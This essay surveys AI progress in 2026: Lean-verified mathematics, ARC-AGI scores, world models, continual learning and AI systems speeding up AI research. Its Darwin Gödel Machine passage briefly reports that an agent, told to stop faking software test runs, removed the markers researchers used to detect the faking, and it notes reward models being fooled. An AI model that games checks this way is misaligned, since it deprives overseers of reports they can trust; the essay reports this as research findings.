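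5. For a very hard problem, the system generates many variants of that problem and trains on them while it is still trying to solve the original.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and Google DeepMind (2024) reported a combined score of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days. According to Engineer News (2026), a successor, AlphaProof Nexus, has solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences.

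### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

In AlphaProof, one specialized system did all the proving, but two systems shared the work on Erdős problem 728 in January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro, a general language model, supplied an informal argument, and Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognized Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. Specialized provers were by then very good at contest mathematics, and *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a difficult contest for undergraduates. But specialized training was becoming less necessary. De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI with no such training translated zlib, a compression library, into Lean and proved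 the code correct for every possible input.

Teams of agents have made much larger proofs possible. In eleven days, dozens of copies of Anthropic's Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to do the same, compiled the code and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. That seems fair, since mathematicians already knew the theorem was true, but the result is impressive evidence of how much formal work agents can complete.

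The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. It was not known to be true until Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in about six weeks and released the proof on November 20, 2026. He began with Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, which relied on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this technique with a chain of transformations and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps.

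A machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the Lean code. It has 17 million lines, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports 175,187 files. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after publication. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the exported proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines, the blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196*.

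A hybrid can therefore produce reliable knowledge even when nobody could check the network's work by reading it. It is less clear how much Lean helped to find the argument rather than confirm it. Lean also didn't give anyone an understanding of the proof. Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

Checkers have practical limits even in mathematics. Lean can verify that a proof proves the statement it is given, but people must make sure that the statement is the one they intended. Checking can also take too long. *h1* (2026) reports that all of its prover's attempts at Erdős problem 125 ran into Lean timeouts.

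In most other work, the checks are weaker. Software tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for, and experiments can refute a scientific hypothesis but may take years. A program can confirm that a bookkeeper's accounts balance, but not that a restaurant receipt was for a business meal. Developers can have another model judge the answers, but reinforcement learning may then reward answers that fool that model. The 2026 results in mathematics do not show how far reasoning skills learned from checkable problems carry over to such work. This matters a great deal for AGI because so much paid work has no easy, reliable test.

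### Chollet's ARC-AGI tests

Program synthesis means searching automatically for a program that meets a requirement. Some developers use it to improve AI itself. It is also a natural approach to the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the first two versions of Chollet's test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. For example, the input in every pair might have blue squares to the left of a gray line, and the output might have their mirror images to the right. The solver has to infer the rule and draw the output for a new input.

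A synthesis program could try combinations of simple operations, such as "find the line" and "reflect", and keep any that reproduce all the examples. With 50 operations there are about 300 million five-step programs and nearly 10^17 ten-step ones, so a neural network is useful for suggesting which to try first. Passing the examples is much weaker evidence that a program is correct than a Lean proof. If every blue square were two columns from the line, "move the squares four columns right" would fit the examples as well as "reflect them", but it would fail on a new grid with different spacing.

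Chollet thinks skill at a particular task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can achieve it with enough training data. He wants to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so his ARC-AGI puzzles are unfamiliar and require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is. People find them manageable. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and that at least two members of the public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2.

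According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, each level of ARC-AGI-3, the version made up of games, is scored by dividing the human's number of actions by the AI's and squaring the result, with a maximum score of 1. An AI that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 gets 25%. Thinking doesn't lower the score, so the test measures how much experience of the game a system needs rather than how much compute.

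| Version | Earlier score | Recent top score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (winner of the 2025 competition) | 91.25% (Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Below 1% (all leading models tested, March 2026) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, harness that preserves reasoning | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) |

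The first big jump came in December 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times the compute. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said no earlier GPT model had shown a comparable ability to adapt to new tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the source of the December 2026 scores, also mentions a network with only 76 million weights that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A year earlier, Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, had reported a score of 37.6% for the best commercial model. A good design can evidently make up for a much smaller size on a narrow set of puzzles.

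Some of the progress may come from practice at this kind of puzzle rather than a general ability to learn. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor, which would be surprising if it had simply become better at acquiring skills. However, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the foundation expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, and Astra needed about half as many as the median person. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas instead of applying known ones.

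### Marcus and Goertzel on built-in structure

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that designers need to build symbolic structure into AI. In one of his examples, a small network learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, it tends to output 1110. During training, every correction to the last output digit pushed it toward 0, so the network never learned to copy that digit. A person would probably infer that the output equals the input, a rule with a variable that works for any number. Marcus wants machines to have such variables from the start, along with rules that operate on them and lasting records of individual people and things. He and Lenat argued in 2023 that language models would need to work with a system like Cyc to become trustworthy.

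Goertzel's OpenCog Hyperon mixes the methods more closely. Its central store, the Atomspace, is a network of nodes and links that can hold facts, rules, goals and programs. The system can inspect and rewrite programs in its own language, MeTTa, because they are in the same store. Logical inference, evolutionary program search and neural networks all work on this store. In the coffee example, a neural network could recognize the upside-down cup in a photo, and the rule could have a strength of 98% and a measure of the evidence behind it. If inference got stuck, program search could look for a better rule in records of past spills. Goertzel calls this mutual help "cognitive synergy" and expects it to make the whole system much more capable than its parts. That is mostly a hope so far, as none of the proofs or record ARC-AGI scores above came from Hyperon, and people or software still have to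 fill the Atomspace with knowledge.

### Language models that use symbolic tools

Defenders of scaling reply that large networks learn symbolic structure by themselves, and the ARC-AGI-3 results support this. Opus 5 translated puzzles into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. Astra developed its own shorthand for each game, with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a solver for a maze game, added modules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. These models routinely use variables, whereas Marcus's small network failed to learn a single one. The models also wrote explicit symbols without being told to, which weakens the claim that such symbols are unnecessary.

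A language model is a hybrid in the ordinary sense when it runs such programs or checks its proofs in Lean, but not when it answers from its weights alone. Astra's shorthand is a borderline case because the symbols are explicit but only the network interprets them, so nothing ensures that the network follows its own rules. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* treats language agents as cognitive architectures like Soar. They have a memory and a decision cycle, but a language model replaces most of the hand-written rules.

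The AAAI survey's question about symbolic techniques is hard to score because the contributions to a result like the Riemann proof can't sensibly be turned into percentages. Claude contributed most of the crucial ideas, and Lean guaranteed that the proof was correct. Marcus can reasonably count the proof as a success for hybrids. But Lean was already checking proofs when AlphaProof fell one point short of a gold medal in 2024, and the main change since then has been in the networks that write the proofs.

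## Learning from experience and models of the world

Several prominent researchers think that language models lack an ability that general intelligence requires, and that neither more compute nor a proof checker will supply it. They disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun thinks it is an understanding of the physical world. Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, think it is the ability to keep learning from experience. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks models generalize badly and so cope poorly with anything unlike their training.

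### LeCun's world models

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for about 12 years before he left in late 2025 to start AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and had about a dozen staff and no product in June. In September LeCun still denied that language models are a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

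*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports one of his arguments, that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot has from all the text online. The amounts of data are at least comparable. If a child's eyes send the brain roughly 2 megabytes a second, 16,000 waking hours come to about 10^14 bytes, or nearly 30 trillion tokens of text. But the number of bytes can't be what matters most, because each second of vision mostly repeats the one before, and children born blind still grow up generally intelligent.

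His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. Suppose a robot has to push a cup across a table. A model that generates video would have to predict every pixel of the next frame, including reflections and the flicker of a lamp. A JEPA predicts a summary instead:

1. An encoder network turns the camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the scene.
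2. A predictor network takes this embedding and a possible action, and outputs the embedding it expects after the action.
3. In training, the encoder also processes the image that really followed, and the algorithm adjusts the networks to bring the two embeddings closer together.

*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) writes the training loss, averaged over many examples, as

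loss = ‖P(E(o), g(a)) − E(o′)‖² + λR

Here o and o′ are the images before and after action a, E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and g puts the action into a form that P can use. The first term is the squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings. R is a penalty that prevents collapse, and λ sets its strength. Without R, the encoder could make the first term zero by giving every image the same embedding, which would make the predictions useless. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, uses a penalty that pushes the embeddings toward a bell-shaped distribution, so they have to differ from one another. The encoder can then leave out the lamp's unpredictable flicker, but it has to keep the cup's position.

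To plan, the robot encodes a picture of its goal, with the cup at the far side of the table. A search procedure then tests sequences of actions inside the model to find one whose predicted embedding ends up close to the goal's. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the usual method, model predictive control, which repeats this search as the robot acts so that new images correct earlier mistakes.

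Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to predict from video and then from a modest amount of robot data. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) notes that it could handle objects in new settings with no further training. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), it needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable system that generates pixels needs about four minutes. Even 16 seconds is far too slow for tasks that require quick reactions, such as catching a falling cup. LeWorldModel has only 15 million weights and trains on one chip in a few hours. Maes and colleagues report that it plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks, performs competitively on a range of control tasks, and reliably detects physically implausible events.

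These results are good for small, cheap systems, but the systems are far from general intelligence. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* calls the performance of earlier JEPA planners "promising yet still limited". Tech Times describes a May 2026 benchmark from LeCun's own research circle that showed current world models to be brittle.

LeCun also says that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions. That looks wrong for simple worlds, since Astra wrote programs that made such predictions for the ARC-AGI-3 games. He may still be right about physical settings such as kitchens and building sites. But LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so AI could meet it and still be bad at jobs such as plumbing.

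### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* applies Sutton's bitter lesson to data. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* summarizes the three eras they describe. In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaGo practiced in closed games. GPT-3 began an era of learning from human writing. AlphaProof, which learned by constantly trying out proofs in Lean, began the era of experience.

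One proposal is to give an agent one continuous stream of experience instead of separate conversations. The agent would act on its surroundings directly, rather than mainly through dialogue with people, and its rewards would be grounded, meaning that they come from measured consequences. Today a person or another model might score a fitness plan by how sensible it looks. A grounded reward would depend on the user's resting heart rate a year later, and the agent would keep adjusting its advice for as long as it worked with that user. A measurement can still be a bad target, since some drugs lower the heart rate without making anyone fitter.

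AlphaProof had an unusually convenient environment because Lean checks each step immediately and allows unlimited restarts. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* calls such domains "grindable" and says this is why AI has been slower to master computer use than mathematics. A thousand agents can't practice on the same Amazon checkout page, because Amazon would block them. Developers can build copies of popular websites, but nobody can rerun an election or the first five years of a business a thousand times. An agent would have to learn such work from very few attempts. An accurate world model would help because the agent could practice inside it, so LeCun's program may become part of Silver and Sutton's.

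### Why networks forget, and three remedies

A network stores all its skills in the same weights, so learning one task can damage another. For example, suppose a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, outputs w1 × x1 + w2 × x2. With both weights equal to 1, it has learned to output 2 when both inputs are 1. Developers then train it to output 3 when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. Because x2 is 0, w2 has no effect on the error, so training changes only w1, which rises to 3. The network now gets the new task right but outputs 4 on the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would have worked for both tasks, but training on the new example alone leaves w2 at 1.

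Neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn new things, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw it in toy networks more than 35 years ago, and large language models still suffer from it, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer. The article contrasts these models with the brain, where the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in largely separate groups of neurons while the neocortex changes slowly. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples in with the new ones, which is practical in a planned training run but harder when a model learns continuously from its users.

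Suppose an AI bookkeeper joins a restaurant and learns over six months that the owner's Friday receipts are for family dinners. The simplest way to retain this is a long context, which lets the model go back to any detail from the six months. But 1,000 hours of material at an ordinary reading speed is nearly 20 million tokens, and in a standard Transformer each new token takes more computation to process as the context grows. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models may also do worse at context lengths beyond those they trained on.

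With external memory, the harness saves notes and searches them when they seem relevant. This is inexpensive, and the owner can read and correct the notes. It depends on the model writing down the right things and finding them again. It suits facts, such as the Friday receipts, better than skills learned through practice, such as spotting a suspicious invoice.

Changing the weights is closest to how people learn, because it compresses experience into a lasting skill. It also brings back the problem of forgetting. A shared model could leak one client's secrets to another, a separate model for each client would be expensive, and either would need retesting as it changed. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, has suggested a compromise in which agents learn on different jobs and the developer periodically trains a central model on what they learned.

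The best recent evidence for remedies that leave a model's weights unchanged is that Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its reasoning. However, remembering the rules of a game is much easier than remembering six months of work in an office. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that developers would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, his prediction looks too optimistic, since Hassabis still lists the problem as unsolved and Patel said in late November that models lack basic learning abilities.

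### Sutskever on generalization

In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that a model with excellent test scores can fix a bug but introduce another, then bring back the first when the user points out the second. He explained this by comparing a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who does very well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because companies train them on every contest problem they can find. He also suspects that developers choose training tasks partly to improve benchmark results, which would make scores rise faster than usefulness.

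Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in learning vision and movement. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them reliably from little data. He concludes that people have a better method of learning, which AI researchers could in principle discover, although he admits that neurons may do more computation than we think. His conclusion seems plausible, but evolution could have supplied general abilities, such as language and spatial reasoning, that people use in mathematics.

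Results from 2026 support both sides. Opus 5's trouble with an unfamiliar mix of rules in Witness fits Sutskever's view, but Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 and AI models' remarkable work in mathematics count against it.

Sutskever also questions the usual picture of AGI as a finished system that can already do every job. By that standard, he says, a human isn't an AGI. He instead imagines a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little at first but can quickly learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

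### How Patel changed his mind

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that AGI was not imminent because models can't learn on the job. He recalled a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objected that nobody can afford a special training run for every such task in every laboratory, whereas a human assistant can pick up each task while working. He added that developers were spending heavily to train models in advance to use web browsers and Excel, which would be pointless if they expected models to learn like humans soon.

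Less than a year later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

| | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do models lack basic human learning abilities? | Yes | Yes |
| Does this limit their usefulness at work? | Yes | Yes |
| Could AI researchers without these abilities still find out how to build them? | "Super implausible" | Yes |
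| Forecast | AI able to automate 95% of desk jobs in a decade or two | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |

The new forecast predicts a more demanding achievement at an earlier date, so a looser definition can't explain the change. Patel had seen AI solve hundreds of important mathematical problems and had come to see AI research as similar work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but still can't be his video editor. He thinks narrow skill is enough, because a computer can check success in AI research using measures such as loss on unseen text or how fast a system masters a new game. A better learning method, he argues, would then help everywhere. The researcher Cindy Wu objects that most of the difficulty is in finding measures that a system can't game.

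### Does a missing ability mean that AGI is far off?

The lack of human-level continual learning in current AI is a reason to expect a long wait for artificial general intelligence only if nobody will soon find a fix and no substitute will do. Patel's 2025 argument was better than most because he saw that this needed defending. He estimated that human-level continual learning would take another five to ten years and argued that automated researchers wouldn't find it sooner.

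Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates the chance of a fix using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The chance that it ends within t years is then t/(T + t). The Transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important invention within three years is 3/12, or 25%. For something as important as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years. The method is crude, and the next big invention might not supply the missing ability. If AGI needs two independent inventions, each with a 25% chance of arriving in time, the chance of getting both is about 6%. Even a 6% chance within a few years makes it hard to say with any confidence that AGI is far off.

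*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* argues that models could transform the economy without learning as people do, because companies would reorganize work around what the models can do. That is probably true, but it would not make the models AGI. LEAP's definition of AGI includes desk jobs that take months to learn, and nobody has shown that notes and long contexts can substitute for that learning.

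In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge was asked in September 2026 what technical obstacle could still prevent superintelligence by 2036. He named weak generalization combined with unsolved continual learning, but thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent.

Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, doubts that automated research will find the fix. He expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering and make experiments far easier, but not to make models "dramatically different in nature". Someone would still need the right idea. Easier experiments might help with that too, since Douglas argues, in an account Patel retells, that researchers could have invented the Transformer two years earlier from ideas already available.

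## AI systems that do AI research

Patel's new forecast assumes that machines can take over the work of improving machines. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, gave the classic argument for this in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
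2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

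By definition, Good's machine would be a better designer than any person, but it doesn't follow that each new machine could design a better one. The first round of improvement seems safe to assume, because people designed the original machine and a better designer should be able to improve on their work. Later rounds would work only if there were still improvements to find and they didn't become too hard to find. Good also treated design as pure thought, whereas AI researchers today have to test their ideas on expensive chips, and even a much cleverer researcher would have to wait for the results.

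Good's argument starts with a machine that is already superintelligent. Recursive self-improvement can begin much earlier, with AI that is worse than the best researchers but does part of their work. It may or may not then speed up enough to become an intelligence explosion.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

At AI companies, self-improvement mostly means that copies of the current model write software, run experiments and prepare data for training a successor, while the current model's weights stay the same. A language model could hardly edit itself directly, as people often imagine a self-improving program doing, because it consists of billions of weights and nobody knows which ones to change to make it, say, a better planner.

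Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out the strictest version of the self-editing idea in 2003. His Gödel machine has a program for its ordinary work, a program that searches for proofs, and a description in formal logic of its hardware, code, surroundings and goal. It can change any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now will yield a higher expected reward than continuing to search. This requirement keeps it from making a small improvement when it would do better to keep searching.

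Suppose the machine sorts a shop's customer records by a slow method. It could prove that a faster method produces the same order in fewer steps, and switch. Proving that a friendlier greeting would bring in more orders is far harder, because the machine would need an exact logical description of the customers. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent logical system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even in principle the machine may miss real improvements because it can't prove them. Nobody has made the design practical.

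The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests each change instead of proving that it will help. It starts with a coding agent made up of a language model and a simple harness. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive. That agent studies a task it failed, proposes a change to its own harness and writes the code. The changed agent then attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it still works. The system keeps weak agents too, because a change that doesn't help at first may lead to a later one that does.

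Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents built themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and started making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. But the system improved only the code around its language model, which never changed. Tests are also easier to game than proofs. When the researchers asked the system to stop agents from pretending to have run software tests, one version removed the markers that the researchers used to detect the pretense.

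Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, improves computer programs. People supply a program and an automatic way to score it, Gemini models suggest edits, and the system builds on the versions that score best. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and simplified a circuit for a future AI chip.

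AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on. It made an important calculation 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. This is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale, since ten such savings would cut training time by less than 10%. AlphaEvolve also needs a quick way to score its results. A computer can time a piece of chip code in seconds, but finding out whether a new training method makes a model a better planner may take weeks.

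### How much of the research AI can do

Suppose a researcher suspects that a network would forget less if it stored each new skill in separate weights. Someone has to choose this idea over others, write the code, and run experiments on small models. Someone must then work out whether a better score really means less forgetting, and build the method into a full training run.

AI is most useful in AI research for coding. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also regularly asks its models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A computer can immediately measure success at this task, as with AlphaEvolve.

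Agents also do much of the work of running experiments. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, the company says that its agents are so good at fixing problems with research software that one team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. OpenAI later published success rates for agents working without human help, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds several more:

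| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Communicating findings and status | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

These rates are approximate, partly because OpenAI used an AI system to judge success in its earlier report. Even so, success rose steeply from March to October, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

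In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim would seem generous without the allowance for human direction, because agents fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks when left alone. People had intervened at least once in over half of the tasks of that length that agents completed successfully.

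Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from the companies' data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer. This is a strong argument against assuming that agents can already work alone for a day on real research. It is a weaker argument against their usefulness, because an agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher hours if the failures are easy to spot.

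Choosing ideas is still mostly human work. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks, like deciding which experiment is worth running, require judgment that a computer can't easily check.

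### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has also made the most detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up AI research. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. The team saw data on training compute, headcount, past efficiency gains and the scores of unreleased models. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

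The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Unreleased models account for part of this result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic estimate, which excluded the newest of these models, was 1.7.

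The result depends heavily on the method. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

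METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by roughly a fifth without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but other causes are possible. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the faster pace. New methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models.

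METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's progress before then may have been unusually slow. It also warns that the index favors tasks that are easy to check. Some growth rates have risen further recently, though, so METR's estimate could be too low. The evidence that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising faster is much stronger than the public evidence that AI is the main reason.

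Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though they described "signs of life" that it soon could. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff with access to its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought, and because making one person faster does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

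Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this, and outsiders can't check its reasoning. Anthropic also canceled a planned review of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

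### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that he shares many of METR's conclusions and that AI is speeding up the company's research, though exactly how much is hard to say. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement. He said that the details of what is driving the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, and he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

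Anthropic had been more cautious in public in August. According to Benzinga (2026), its risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, but that the company did not believe the pace had doubled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report with a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

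With so much uncertainty, measurements can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the difference can matter for a safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR later wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes her and adds that the assessment led many people to shorten their timelines.

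### Google DeepMind's finding

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported in the safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model that its AI research had not accelerated significantly overall (summarized in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ*, 2026). AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need human work. The share of changes that developers hand entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People still choose research directions, design experiments and diagnose problems in training.

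This result is closer to METR's than it first appears. DeepMind's internal index, based on 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, 2026, about 1.3 times the earlier rate of 0.091. That speedup is at the low end of what METR considers plausible for Anthropic. The difference is not statistically significant, but about six months of data is too little to rule out a modest speedup. DeepMind attributes Argon's above-trend score to more investment and compute. It also surveyed only 12 senior leaders and specialists, so its finding relies partly on personal judgment, which METR distrusts.

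Google's leaders have been more enthusiastic in public. Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, said around the time of the report that Gemini models already help to create their successors. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. AI can do much of the work without making the whole process much faster if researchers still have to wait for compute or human decisions. Kavukcuoglu's remark seems harder to reconcile with the October finding than Brin's, though he may have had newer models in mind. An index is better evidence than an interview remark, but his comment is a reason not to assume that the October finding still holds.

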